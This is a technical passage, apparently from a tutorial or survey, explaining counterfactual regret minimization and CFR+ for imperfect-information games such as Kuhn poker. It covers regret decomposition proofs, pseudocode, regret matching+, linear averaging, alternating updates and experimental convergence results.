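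With counterfactual weights, the regret for right keeps rising while the player is not staying. It equals the regret for left after the third round. Staying then begins to look better, and from the ninth round the player sometimes stays again.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a similar reason for the weighting, that it keeps updates from vanishing at rarely visited information sets. The weighting does this only at sets that are rarely visited because of the player's own choices. If player 2 never bets, player 1's counterfactual values after a bet are all zero, and the regrets there don't change. This doesn't increase player 1's overall regret, because nothing player 1 does there affects the result against such an opponent.

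### The decomposition

Let τ be any alternative strategy for player 1, held fixed for all *T* iterations, and let *q*(*I*) be the probability that τ's own moves allow the game to reach *I*. Player 1's regret against τ, meaning how much more τ would have earned in total against the same opposing strategies, is exactly

regret against τ = Σ_I *q*(*I*) × Σ_a τ(*I*, *a*) × *R*(*I*, *a*)

where *I* runs over player 1's information sets. The inner sum is the local regret against τ, that is, the regret at one set for choosing as τ would have chosen there. Sets that τ avoids drop out of the total.

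To prove this, take a single iteration and let *G*(*I*) be the amount of counterfactual value that player 1 would gain by switching from the current strategy to τ at *I* and at every later decision. The switch happens in two stages. First, player 1 chooses the action at *I* according to τ but keeps the current strategy afterwards. By the definition of counterfactual regret, this gains

*g*(*I*) = Σ_a τ(*I*, *a*) × *r*(*I*, *a*)

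Second, player 1 switches to τ at the later decisions too. After an action *a*, the hand may end without another decision by player 1, in which case the second stage changes nothing. Otherwise it reaches one of player 1's next information sets. Write *J* for such a set. A state in *J* has the weight of its ancestor in *I* multiplied by the probabilities of the chance and opponent moves in between. Player 1's own action *a* does not enter the weight. The counterfactual value of *a* at *I* is therefore simply the sum of the values at the next sets, plus the weighted payoffs of the hands that have ended, and any gain at *J* adds directly to the gain from *a*. So

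*G*(*I*) = *g*(*I*) + Σ_a τ(*I*, *a*) × Σ_J *G*(*J*), where *J* runs over the next sets after *a*

Now work up the tree. At player 1's last decisions there are no next sets, and *G*(*I*) = *g*(*I*). One decision earlier, each of these gains is multiplied by the probability that τ takes the action leading to it, and so on at every step up. By the time the calculation reaches player 1's first decisions, each *g*(*I*) has picked up the product of all τ's action probabilities on the way to *I*, which is *q*(*I*). The gains at the first decisions add up to the gain for the whole game. For one iteration, then,

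*u*(τ, σ₂) − *u*(σ₁, σ₂) = Σ_I *q*(*I*) × *g*(*I*)

The alternative strategy τ is the same in every iteration, so the factors *q*(*I*) and τ(*I*, *a*) are too, and summing over the iterations turns each *r*(*I*, *a*) into *R*(*I*, *a*). The choice of weight matters most here because it keeps the player's changing reach probabilities out of the sum. The alternative's fixed reach probabilities are applied only after summing.

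The proof also needs perfect recall. Without it, *J* could come after two different actions, so τ would have no single reach probability at *J* and the step up the tree would fail.

*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) derives the bound by working forwards. The proof starts from the current strategy and switches to the alternative at the player's first decision, then at the second, and so on. Each strategy in this chain differs from the next at only one level, so the difference between their payoffs is the gain at that level. These gains add up to the total gain from switching at every level.

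The decomposition can be checked on Kuhn poker. In the first iteration player 1 earns 1/8 of a chip on average, the sum of the three starting values −7/24, 1/24 and 3/8. Opening with a bet on every card would have earned −1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2 = 1/2, which is 3/8 more. A player who always bets never reaches the later information sets, so the decomposition counts only the three starting sets. Their local regrets are 1/8 each, which also gives 3/8. Another alternative always passes, then folds the jack and calls with the queen and the king. Its local regrets sum to −3/8 at the starting sets and 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 at the later ones, for a total of 1/24. Playing this strategy earns 1/6 on average, which is also 1/24 more than 1/8.

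### From local regrets to total regret

The 2007 theorem follows in three steps. At each information set, a weighted average of the regrets cannot exceed the largest of them. Replacing a negative maximum by zero cannot make the sum smaller. And since *q*(*I*) is a probability, replacing it by 1 cannot make the sum smaller either, now that no term is negative. Whatever τ is, then,

player 1's regret ≤ Σ_I max(0, max over *a* of *R*(*I*, *a*))

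If the average regret at every information set goes to zero, so does the average regret of the whole strategy, and the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved the inequality directly, by induction up the tree. Gibson and colleagues gave the exact version in the 2012 paper *Efficient Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Games with Many Player Actions*, after co-author Burch noticed the underlying equality. The inequality can be quite loose. After the first iteration of Kuhn poker, the positive local regrets add up to 3/8 + 5/12 = 19/24, about twice player 1's actual regret of 3/8, because no single alternative strategy can both bet at the start and collect the gains that come after passing.

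The local regrets must still be added together to bound the total regret. Chakrabarti, Grand-Clément and Kroer (2024), in *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes*, describe the total as bounded by the maximum of the local regrets, but in this example that maximum is 1/4, which is less than the true total.

The argument holds for any method that keeps regret low at each information set, not only regret matching. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) stresses this point, but adds that regret matching and its relatives are by far the most effective choice in practice. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) calls the general result laminar regret decomposition and states that if every local method has regret of order √*T*, so does the whole strategy.

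### The algorithm

A CFR program keeps two tables, each with one entry for each action at each information set. One table holds the cumulative regrets, and the other holds a running total from which the program computes the average strategy at the end. In the pseudocode below, `p0`, `p1` and `p2` are the reach probabilities of chance, player 1 and player 2, and `walk` returns player 1's average payoff from a given state onwards.

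```
regret[I, a] = 0 and total[I, a] = 0, for every I and a

repeat T times:
    for every information set I:
        strategy[I] = regret matching applied to regret[I]
    value[I, a] = 0, for every I and a

    walk(start of the game, 1, 1, 1)

    for every information set I and action a:
        current = sum over b of strategy[I, b] * value[I, b]
        regret[I, a] += value[I, a] - current
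        total[I, a]  += own_reach[I] * strategy[I, a]

average strategy at I: total[I, a] / sum over b of total[I, b]

walk(h, p0, p1, p2):
    if h is an end state:
        return player 1's payoff at h

    if chance moves at h:
        return sum over a of
            prob(a) * walk(h + a, p0 * prob(a), p1, p2)

    I = the information set that contains h
    for each action a:
        if player 1 moves at h:
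            x[a] = walk(h + a, p0, p1 * strategy[I, a], p2)
            value[I, a] += p0 * p2 * x[a]
            own_reach[I] = p1
        else:
            x[a] = walk(h + a, p0, p1, p2 * strategy[I, a])
            value[I, a] -= p0 * p1 * x[a]
            own_reach[I] = p2
    return sum over a of strategy[I, a] * x[a]
```

The walk visits every state once. On the way down, it multiplies each move's probability into the share of whoever made the move. On the way back up, it returns payoffs and, at each decision, adds the state's contribution to the counterfactual values of the information set. The minus sign in player 2's branch turns player 1's payoffs into player 2's. *Revisiting Game Representations* (2021) describes a similar single forward and backward pass that multiplies in the chance and opponent shares at the end states. Burch's recursive version also does this, and all three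 versions produce identical values.

The strategy must stay fixed during the walk. At the start of Kuhn poker, player 1's queen appears in two states, once against the jack and once against the king, and the program must add the regrets from both before they are meaningful. Changing the strategy between the two visits would let player 1's play depend on a card player 1 cannot see. The pseudocode therefore collects the values in a temporary table and updates the regrets afterwards. Neller and Lanctot's teaching program for Kuhn poker can update them immediately because it deals one random pair of cards per iteration, so it visits each information set at most once. Their program is a sampled version of CFR, a family of algorithms that Lanctot and colleagues describe in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*.

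### Averaging the strategies

The running total weights each iteration's strategy by the player's own reach probability:

average strategy(*I*, *a*) = Σₜ π₁ᵗ(*I*) σₜ(*I*, *a*) / Σₜ π₁ᵗ(*I*)

Here π₁ᵗ(*I*) is player 1's own contribution to the probability of reaching *I* in iteration *t*. The average strategy is weighted by this contribution alone, while the regrets are weighted by the contributions of the opponent and chance.

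The link between regret and equilibrium requires the average strategy to be equivalent to drawing one of the *T* past strategies at random before the hand and following it to the end. If the hand has reached *I*, a past strategy that usually goes there is more likely to have been drawn than one that hardly ever does, so its choice at *I* should count for more, in proportion to its reach. Burch gives the same rule in terms of the sequence form, which describes a strategy by listing, for each action, the player's own probability of making all the moves up to and including it. Payoffs are linear in these numbers, so one can average them directly and then divide to recover the probabilities at each decision.

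Averaging without the weight can turn good strategies into a bad one. Suppose player 1 holds the king in Kuhn poker and alternates between two strategies. In odd iterations, player 1 always passes and then calls any bet. In even iterations, player 1 always bets, so the instruction for facing a bet after a pass is never used, but it happens to be "fold". Neither strategy ever folds a king in play. The weighted average never does either, because it bets half the time and otherwise passes and calls. The plain average of the probabilities also passes half the time, but then folds to half of the bets.

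Against an opponent who always bets after a pass, the plain average folds player 1's king a quarter of the time. Each fold loses one chip where a call would have won two, so the mistake costs 3/4 of a chip per king, or 1/4 of a chip per hand. More iterations of the same kind would not reduce this loss.

The two averages already differ after two iterations of CFR on Kuhn poker. When the player holds the king and faces a bet after passing, the first strategy calls half the time and has an own reach of 1/2, while the second always calls and has an own reach of zero. The correct average, weighted by own reach, therefore calls half the time, while the plain average calls three times in four. The plain average plays better here, but the equality between regret and the gap does not apply to it. An information set whose total weight is zero never comes up when the player uses the average strategy,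 so any choice works there. Neller and Lanctot's program uses equal probabilities.

### How many iterations the theory demands

The bound on the error combines the 2007 theorem with the regret matching bound from the previous section. Let Δ be the difference between a player's highest and lowest payoffs in the game. At any information set, the counterfactual values of two actions differ by at most Δ multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there, and so by at most Δ. Regret matching then keeps each local regret below Δ√(|*A*| *T*), where |*A*| is the largest number of actions at any set. Adding up the player's |*I*| information sets and dividing by *T* gives

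average regret ≤ Δ |*I*| √|*A*| / √*T*

for each player. Exploitability is the mean of the two players' average regrets, so the same expression bounds it if both players have |*I*| information sets.

Kuhn poker is small enough that Kuhn solved it by hand. Its payoffs run from −2 to 2, so Δ is 4. Each player has six information sets with two actions each, so the bound is 4 × 6 × √2 / √*T*, or about 33.9 / √*T*. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.001 chips therefore takes about 1.15 billion iterations.

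The bound is loose partly because it gives every information set the full payoff range. Player 1 holds the queen in only one deal out of three, so the values at the queen's sets can differ by at most 4/3, not 4. Zinkevich and colleagues used this to derive a tighter bound for poker. For any sequence of bets, the probabilities of the cards a player may hold add up to 1, so all the information sets that share that sequence together add no more to the bound than a single set with the full range Δ. Each Kuhn player acts after two possible betting sequences, so the bound counts two sets instead of six. In this form the bound does not depend on the number of cards in the deck.

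The bound also adds up information sets that no single alternative strategy could visit together. Lanctot and colleagues grouped a player's sets by the player's own past actions and counted each group of *n* sets as only √*n*. This works because the probabilities that chance and the opponent contribute to reaching the sets in a group sum to at most one. In the 2012 work, Gibson and colleagues weighted each group by the reach probability of a best response. Because a best response can choose a single action at each decision, their count grows with the number of decisions a player can make in one hand rather than with the number of combinations of the player's possible choices. Burch added the probabilities of chance events to the weights.

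| Way of counting the information sets | Count for player 1 in Kuhn poker | Count for player 2 | Iterations that guarantee exploitability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every set in full | 6 | 6 | 1.15 billion |
| Grouped by the player's own past actions | 2√3 ≈ 3.46 | √6 ≈ 2.45 | 280 million |
| Weighted by the probability of the cards | 2 | 2 | 128 million |
| Burch's combination | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 93 million |

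Kuhn poker is too small for these refinements to make much difference. In heads-up limit hold'em, Burch's bound on the regret is at least 26,000 times smaller than the 2012 bound. The number of iterations the guarantee requires grows with the square of the bound, so it falls by a factor of at least 600 million.

Even the best of these figures is for the worst case, in which the payoffs at every information set, in every iteration, are as unfavourable to the learner as possible. In self-play the payoffs come from an opponent who is also learning and is not trying to keep the other player's regrets high. The regret matching bound was already very loose for matching pennies, where there is no game tree to make it looser. In their 2007 poker experiments, which used sampling, Zinkevich and colleagues found that the number of iterations needed grew in proportion to the number of information sets,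 while the general bound grows with the square of that number.

### Memory

CFR runs regret matching separately at each information set, so a program doesn't need to store anything about combinations of choices at different sets. It keeps two numbers for each action, the cumulative regret and the cumulative strategy, so memory grows linearly with the number of information sets. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets with 2 actions each, so CFR stores 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 numbers. Leduc hold'em has 672 actions across its 288 information sets, so CFR stores 1,344. The pseudocode's temporary table of values adds one more number per action. Burch shows how to avoid this table in poker by walking through the public betting and handling all the private hands at once.

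The game tree itself takes up almost no memory, because the program can generate each state from the rules when it reaches it and discard it on the way back up the tree. This saves a lot of memory when information sets contain many states. Limit hold'em has about 9.2 × 10¹⁷ game states and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets, so on average nearly 3,000 states share each set of regrets. Earlier methods based on linear programming had to store a payoff for every pair of compatible action sequences, and Burch describes CFR as a response to their memory use.

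Even with linear growth, large games need more memory than ordinary computers have. Burch calculates that, after merging hands that differ only in their suits, a complete strategy for limit hold'em takes 131 terabytes at four bytes per number. CFR also needs a table of regrets of the same size, which brings the total to 262 terabytes.

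## Regret matching+ and linear averaging: the changes that made CFR+

CFR+ keeps the structure of CFR and its two tables. Tammelin and colleagues list four differences between CFR+ and CFR as Zinkevich and colleagues first published and used it:

| | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Rule at each information set | regret matching | regret matching+ (RM+) |
| Weight of iteration *t* in the average strategy | 1 | *t* |
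| Order of updates | both players at once | one player after the other |
| Part of the game tree visited per iteration | often a random sample | all of it |

The first two differences change only two lines of the CFR pseudocode:

```
regret[I, a] = max(regret[I, a] + value[I, a] - current, 0)
total[I, a] += t * own_reach[I] * strategy[I, a]
```

Neither line needs more memory or noticeably more time than the one it replaces. Alternating updates also matter a great deal for speed, but programmers were already using them with plain CFR, and experiments comparing the two algorithms mostly use them for both.

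### Regret matching+

Regret matching gives no probability to an action with negative regret, but it remembers how negative the regret is. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, proposed forgetting it. Let *r*ₜ(*a*) = *v*ₜ(*a*) − *w*ₜ be the regret that round *t* adds for action *a*. RM+ keeps a stored value *Q* that starts at zero and follows

*Q*ₜ(*a*) = max(*Q*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + *r*ₜ(*a*), 0)

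and it plays each action in proportion to its stored value:

σₜ(*a*) = *Q*ₜ₋₁(*a*) / Σ_b *Q*ₜ₋₁(*b*)

Regret matching+ plays all actions equally often when every stored value is zero, as at the start. Burch and colleagues proved that once a stored value becomes positive, at least one is positive in every later round. This is because each round's regrets, weighted by the stored values, sum to zero, a fact also used to prove the regret bound. If one action in use has negative regret, another must have positive regret, so its stored value rises.

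The table shows the effect of the reset by repeating the earlier run of skewed matching pennies with RM+ in place of regret matching. Both players still update simultaneously, and at equilibrium both show heads two-thirds of the time. Stored values list heads first. The last two columns give the gap of the average strategies, first with equal weights and then with weight *t* for round *t*.

| Round | Row: chance of heads | Column: chance of heads | Row stored values | Column stored values | Gap, equal weights | Gap, linear weights |
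|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.75 | 0.75, 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3, 0.75 | 0.75, 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.6, 0 | 0.75, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.38 | 3.6, 2.54 | 0, 2.35 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0 | 1.12, 6.06 | 0.72, 2.35 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0, 6.66 | 4.24, 1.28 | 1.36 | 2.05 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.92, 6.66 | 5.63, 0 | 1.36 | 1.88 |

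The two runs differ most for the column player. After round 2, regret matching held regrets of (0.75, −6.75), and the column player did not show tails again until round 7 because the regret for tails first had to rise above zero. RM+ holds (0.75, 0) instead. In round 3 the row player mostly shows heads, so the regret for tails rises by 1.2, and in round 4 the column player shows tails with probability 1.2/1.95, or about 0.62. The row player also returns to tails sooner, in round 5 instead of round 10.

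RM+ reacts more quickly than regret matching, but it takes more than seven rounds to show its advantage in this game. After seven rounds, its equally weighted average is further from equilibrium, with a gap of 1.36 against 0.94 for regret matching, because the players overshoot. Linear weights exaggerate the swings because they count the latest rounds more heavily.

### The same guarantee as regret matching

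Tammelin and colleagues proved that RM+ has the same regret bound as regret matching, even though it discards information about its regrets. If the payoffs of two actions in the same round never differ by more than *L*, the regret of RM+ after *T* rounds is at most *L*√(|*A*|*T*).

The proof first shows that the stored value is never below the true regret. Replacing a negative number by zero can only raise it, so in every round the stored value changes by at least the round's regret:

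*Q*ₜ(*a*) − *Q*ₜ₋₁(*a*) ≥ *r*ₜ(*a*)

Both the stored value and the true regret start at zero, so adding up the rounds gives *Q*ₜ(*a*) ≥ *R*ₜ(*a*). After round 4 of the run above, the column player's stored value for tails is 2.35, while the true regret is −0.75 − 6 + 1.2 + 1.15 = −4.40.

We still need to show that the stored values cannot grow too fast. The sum-of-squares proof for regret matching also works when the stored values replace the positive regrets. The only new step is to note that resetting a negative number to zero shrinks its square. No stored value can therefore exceed *L*√(|*A*|*T*). The true regret is never above the stored value, so it has the same bound.

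CFR works with any regret minimiser at the information sets, so this result carries over to whole games. With RM+ and equal weights in the average, CFR has the same worst-case error as before, so the bounds give no reason to expect RM+ to be faster. Schmid wrote in 2021 that nobody really knows where the speed of CFR+ comes from.

RM+ has a proven advantage over regret matching in some games that are not zero-sum. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues on two-player potential games, in which a single function gives what either player gains by switching strategies. RM+ converges in these games, while regret matching may need exponentially many iterations.

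### Tracking regret

Tammelin and colleagues offered a partial explanation for RM+'s advantage. Ordinary regret compares a player's total payoff with that of the best single action over all rounds. In self-play the opponent is also learning, so the best reply changes over time, and a player who does as well as the best fixed action may still adapt very slowly.

Tracking regret uses a more demanding comparison, in which the alternative may change its action up to *k* − 1 times over the *T* rounds. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary regret.

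*Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) gives an example with two actions, left and right, and 2*N* rounds. For the first *N* rounds left has a payoff of 1 and right has a payoff of −1, and for the last *N* rounds the payoffs are swapped. With *N* = 1,000, regret matching begins by mixing the two actions equally, which earns 0. Left then has regret 1 and right has regret −1, so the player chooses left, and right's regret falls by 2 each round until it reaches −1,999. After the swap, right's regret rises by 2 each round and becomes positive only after the last round. The player therefore chooses left in all 1,999 rounds after the first and finishes with a total of −1.

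The regret is only 1, which is excellent by the usual standard, because playing either action throughout would have earned 0. But switching actions once, at the right time, would have earned 2,000, so the tracking regret is 2,001. In general the tracking regret is *T* + 1, so its average never goes to zero. Burch shows that Hedge fails in the same way on this sequence.

At the start of round 1,001, RM+ has stored values of 1 for left and 0 for right. The player chooses left once more and loses 1, which raises the stored value for right to 2. The player then chooses right with probability 2/3 in round 1,002 and always chooses right from round 1,003 on. The player falls short of the switching alternative by 1 in the opening round, 2 in round 1,001 and 2/3 in round 1,002, a total of 3⅔ however long the game lasts.

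For any sequence of payoffs, the tracking regret of RM+ is at most *kL*√(|*A*|*T*). The proof takes one stretch at a time. Suppose the alternative plays action *a* from round *s* to round *e*. Each round's regret is no larger than the change in the stored value, so the regret over the stretch is at most

*Q*ₑ(*a*) − *Q*ₛ₋₁(*a*) ≤ *Q*ₑ(*a*) ≤ *L*√(|*A*|*T*)

The first inequality holds because stored values are never negative. Summing over the *k* stretches gives the bound. With regret matching, the corresponding difference is *R*ₑ(*a*) − *R*ₛ₋₁(*a*), and *R*ₛ₋₁(*a*) may be a very large negative number, as it is for the action right in the example.

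Average tracking regret therefore goes to zero as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than √*T*. Some other algorithms have better bounds. Burch names AdaNormalHedge, whose bound grows with √(*kT*) instead of *k*√*T*.

How much this bound explains is uncertain, and Tammelin and colleagues called it a hint. It formalises the column player's delay in matching pennies. But it covers the worst case for a single player facing arbitrary payoffs, and for *k* above 1 it is larger than the ordinary bound, which regret matching also satisfies. It does not imply a faster rate for the gap when two copies of RM+ play each other.

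### Linear averaging

The theorem linking regret to equilibrium gives every iteration the same weight in the average strategy. CFR+ gives iteration *t* the weight *t*, so that a player's average becomes

2/(*T*² + *T*) × Σₜ *t* σₜ

The factor in front makes the weights sum to 1, since 1 + 2 + … + *T* = (*T*² + *T*)/2. At each information set, the player's own reach probability multiplies the weight, as in plain CFR.

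Early strategies are usually poor because players start by choosing at random and then swing between extremes. With equal weights, their influence fades slowly. After 1,000 iterations, the first strategy still has a weight of 1/1,000, and the first hundred together have 10%. With linear weights, the first strategy has a weight of about 1/500,000, and the first hundred together have about 1%.

Tammelin's 2014 version added an averaging delay *d*. Iteration *t* gets the weight max(*t* − *d*, 0), so the first *d* iterations do not count. He regarded averaging as optional. In his experiments, the current strategy of CFR+ either came close to an equilibrium or reached an approximate one, and the weighted average only improved on it. But according to *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026), Cai and colleagues found that the current strategy of RM+ fails to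 converge even on a 3 × 3 matrix game.

To justify linear weights, Tammelin and colleagues imagined a longer run in which the pair of strategies from iteration *t* appears *t* times in a row. The usual theorem applies to this longer run, and its equally weighted average is the linearly weighted average of the original. The remaining step is to bound each player's regret over the longer run, which for an action *a* is the weighted sum Σₜ *t* *r*ₜ(*a*).

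The key lemma concerns any sequence of numbers *x*₁, …, *x*_T whose running totals never go below zero and whose final total is at most *B*. For every such sequence,

Σₜ *t* *x*ₜ ≤ *T* × *B*

Tammelin and colleagues proved it by showing that the sequence with the largest weighted sum can have no negative entries. There is also a one-line argument. Write *S*ₜ for the running total after *t* terms. Rearranging the weighted sum gives

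Σₜ *t* *x*ₜ = *T* *S*_T − (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*_T₋₁)

Every running total is at least zero, so the right side is at most *T* *S*_T, and *S*_T is at most *B*.

Now let *x*ₜ be the change in the stored value of an action in round *t*. The running totals are the stored values themselves, which RM+ never lets fall below zero, and the last one is at most *L*√(|*A*|*T*). Since the round's regret never exceeds the change in the stored value,

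Σₜ *t* *r*ₜ(*a*) ≤ *T* × *L*√(|*A*|*T*)

Dividing by the total weight (*T*² + *T*)/2 leaves an average of less than 2*L*√|*A*| / √*T*, twice the bound for equal weights.

For a whole game, the bounds at all the information sets add up as they do for CFR. If the two players have |*I*₁| and |*I*₂| information sets and *L* is the range of payoffs in the game, the exploitability of the linearly weighted average is at most

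(|*I*₁| + |*I*₂|) × *L*√|*A*| / √*T*

In Kuhn poker, CFR+'s bound on exploitability after *T* iterations is 67.9/√*T*, compared with 33.9/√*T* for CFR. CFR+ therefore needs four times as many iterations as CFR, or about 4.6 billion, to guarantee an exploitability of 0.001 chips. The 2015 proof overlooked a complication caused by alternating updates, but Burch and colleagues later repaired the proof without changing the bound.

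The rearrangement works for any weights that never decrease, not only linear ones. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, proved that the bound for such weights is the bound for equal weights multiplied by the ratio of the last weight to the average weight. This ratio is never less than 1, because the weights never decrease. It is 1 for equal weights, just under 2 for linear weights and just under 3 for weights of *t*². Although the bound is worse for *t*² than for linear weights, Brown and Sandholm found that CFR+ converged faster with *t*², and they used *t*² in all their experiments.

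Tammelin's delay also fits this argument and raises the linear bound by a factor of about *T*/(*T* − *d*). The limit hold'em computation ran for 1,579 iterations and left the first 200 out of the average, which raises the bound by only 14%.

### Why the proof does not cover plain CFR

The lemma applies only when the running totals never go below zero. Under regret matching the running totals are the true regrets, which can stay negative for a long time. In the earlier matching pennies run, the column player's regret for tails changed by −0.75, −6, 0.75, 3, 3, 3 and 0.6 over seven rounds, for a total of 3.6. If the lemma applied, the linearly weighted sum would be at most 7 × 3.6 = 25.2. It is 38.7, because the large negative change came early, when the weight was small, and the positive changes that offset it came later.

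In Burch's left-and-right sequence, the linearly weighted regret for right under regret matching is 2*N*² + 1, and the weights add up to 2*N*² + *N*. The weighted average regret therefore approaches 1 as the sequence gets longer, even though the equally weighted average goes to zero. So regret matching with linear weights does not guarantee that the weighted average regret goes to zero against arbitrary payoffs.

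This does not prove that CFR with linear averaging fails in self-play, where the payoffs are not arbitrary, but in practice linear weights slow its convergence. Tammelin and colleagues observed this in Rhode Island hold'em, and Burch observed it in Leduc hold'em. Weighting both the regrets and the average strategy by *t* restores a guarantee for regret matching, and Brown and Sandholm built a variant called linear CFR on that idea.

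### What the experiments measured

In 2014 Tammelin tested CFR+ on one-card poker against the fastest version of CFR he had found for that game. Like CFR+, that version updated the players alternately and visited the whole tree. He varied the size of the deck from a handful of cards to about 4,000 and counted the iterations needed to bring exploitability below one thousandth of a bet per hand. The average strategy of CFR+ needed fewer than a tenth as many iterations as CFR. Its current strategy did less well, and converged slowly when the deck was small. He saw a similar advantage in a part of no-limit Texas hold'em that started after the first round of betting and allowed three bet sizes.

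In 2015, Tammelin and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes by comparing CFR, CFR+, CFR with only RM+, and CFR with only linear averaging. They tested all four on Rhode Island hold'em, an artificial poker game with about four million information sets. Each player has one private card, and a public card appears before each of the last two of three betting rounds. RM+ alone beat CFR, and adding linear averaging improved it further. Linear averaging without RM+ did worse than plain CFR, so it helped only in combination with RM+.

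Poker might be a special case, so they also ran experiments on matrix games, in which each player makes a single choice. One was skewed matching pennies. The other ten had 1,000 actions per player. They drew each payoff in these ten games independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and averaged the results over the ten.

| Game | Target exploitability | CFR iterations | CFR+ iterations |
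|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random 1000 × 1000 | 0.001 | 510 | 83 |
| Random 1000 × 1000 | 0.0001 | more than 10,000 | 331 |
| Random 1000 × 1000 | 0.000001 | more than 10,000 | 4,836 |

An iteration takes almost the same amount of computation in both algorithms, so comparing iteration counts is fair. In the random games, CFR+'s lead grows with the accuracy required, from a factor of 6 at 0.001 to more than 30 at 0.0001. The matching pennies figures are less reliable because they record when each algorithm first reached the target, and the exploitability of both fluctuates widely in that game.

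Burch extended the comparison to more games and estimated how fast exploitability falls. If it falls like 1/*T*ˣ, a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of *T* is a straight line with slope −*x*. To stop the fluctuations from distorting the fit, he kept only measurements that no later one exceeded. Both algorithms used alternating updates. In the game trees they also used a small modification that passes up the tree the value of a player's newly updated strategy instead of the old strategy's value. Burch found this slightly faster but did not prove it correct. The table gives *x* for the average strategies over the last 90% of the iterations. The proven bounds correspond to *x* = 0.5.

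| Game | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island hold'em | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| Random 1000 × 1000 | 0.74 | 1.69 |
| Blotto (21 × 21) | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Skewed rock-paper-scissors | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Skewed matching pennies | 0.81 | 0.83 |

In Blotto, each player splits 16 units into three numbers and compares them pairwise with the opponent's. Both algorithms did better than the bound in every game. In the three larger games, running ten times as many iterations reduced exploitability by a factor of more than 30 for CFR+ and between 4 and 8 for CFR. From these rates, Burch estimated that CFR would need about 200,000 iterations to match 1,000 iterations of CFR+ in Rhode Island hold'em, and more than seven million in Leduc hold'em and the random games.

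CFR and CFR+ converge at nearly identical rates in Kuhn poker and matching pennies. CFR+ was still ahead in Kuhn poker within three iterations, but in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors its average strategy took between 100 and 1,000 iterations to become consistently less exploitable than CFR's. Its tenfold lead in matching pennies looks more like a constant-factor advantage than a better rate.

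In Burch's run of matching pennies, neither player had a negative regret for any action after iteration 41, under either CFR or CFR+. RM+ and regret matching are the same rule when there are no negative values to reset, so from then on the algorithms differed only in their starting points and in how they averaged. Burch conjectures that CFR and CFR+ eventually behave alike in every game, once the actions used in equilibrium play have all gained positive regret and kept it. Nobody has proved this. He adds that it hardly affects the choice between them, because only the early iterations matter in practice, and CFR+ is faster there.

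## Alternating updates: the repaired proof and the unexplained speed-up

Burch used alternating updates for both CFR and CFR+, so his comparison doesn't measure how much the order of updates contributes. A step in the first convergence proof of CFR+ fails under alternating updates. Alternating updates also speed up the algorithm by a large factor, and nobody has fully explained why.

### The order of operations

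Let *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ be the strategies of players 1 and 2 at the start of round *t*. Under simultaneous updates, both players calculate their regrets from (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) and then both change strategy. Under alternating updates, player 1 calculates regrets from (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) and switches to *x*ₜ₊₁. Player 2 then calculates regrets against player 1's new strategy, using (*x*ₜ₊₁, *y*ₜ), and switches to *y*ₜ₊₁.

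In a game tree this takes two passes per iteration, one for each player, where simultaneous updates need only one. The loop in Tammelin's 2014 report works like this:

```
for t = 1 to T:
    for player i = 1, then player 2:
        strategy[I] = RM+ applied to regret[I], for every I
        walk the tree, collecting value[I, a] at player i's sets
        at player i's sets:
            regret[I, a] = max(regret[I, a] + value[I, a] - current, 0)
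        at the other player's sets:
            total[I, a] += t * own_reach[I] * strategy[I, a]
```

During player 1's pass, the program adds *y*ₜ to player 2's running total. During player 2's pass, it adds player 1's new strategy, *x*ₜ₊₁, to player 1's total. Player 1's average therefore leaves out the opening strategy and extends one update further than player 2's.

The table repeats the skewed matching pennies run with RM+, but now the row player updates first. The last column gives how much the row player's update raises its payoff against the column player's current strategy.

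| Round | Row's chance of heads, before | Column's chance of heads | Row's chance of heads, after | Row's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.400 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.009 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.368 |

After seven simultaneous rounds, RM+ had a gap of 1.36 with equal weights and 1.88 with linear weights. With alternating updates, the gaps were 0.35 and 0.26. The swings were also smaller. From round 3 on, neither player came close to always showing the same side, whereas in the simultaneous run both players were still doing so in rounds 4 to 7.

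### Zero regret and a gap of one half

The theorem that links regret to equilibrium needs the payoffs from actual play to cancel when the two players' regrets are added. They do not cancel under alternating updates, because player 1's regret contains the sum of *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) and player 2's contains the sum of *u*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *y*ₜ). Tammelin and colleagues used the theorem in their 2015 proof despite this. In *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018), Farina, Kroer and Sandholm pointed out the error and gave a small counterexample, which Burch and colleagues restated as follows.

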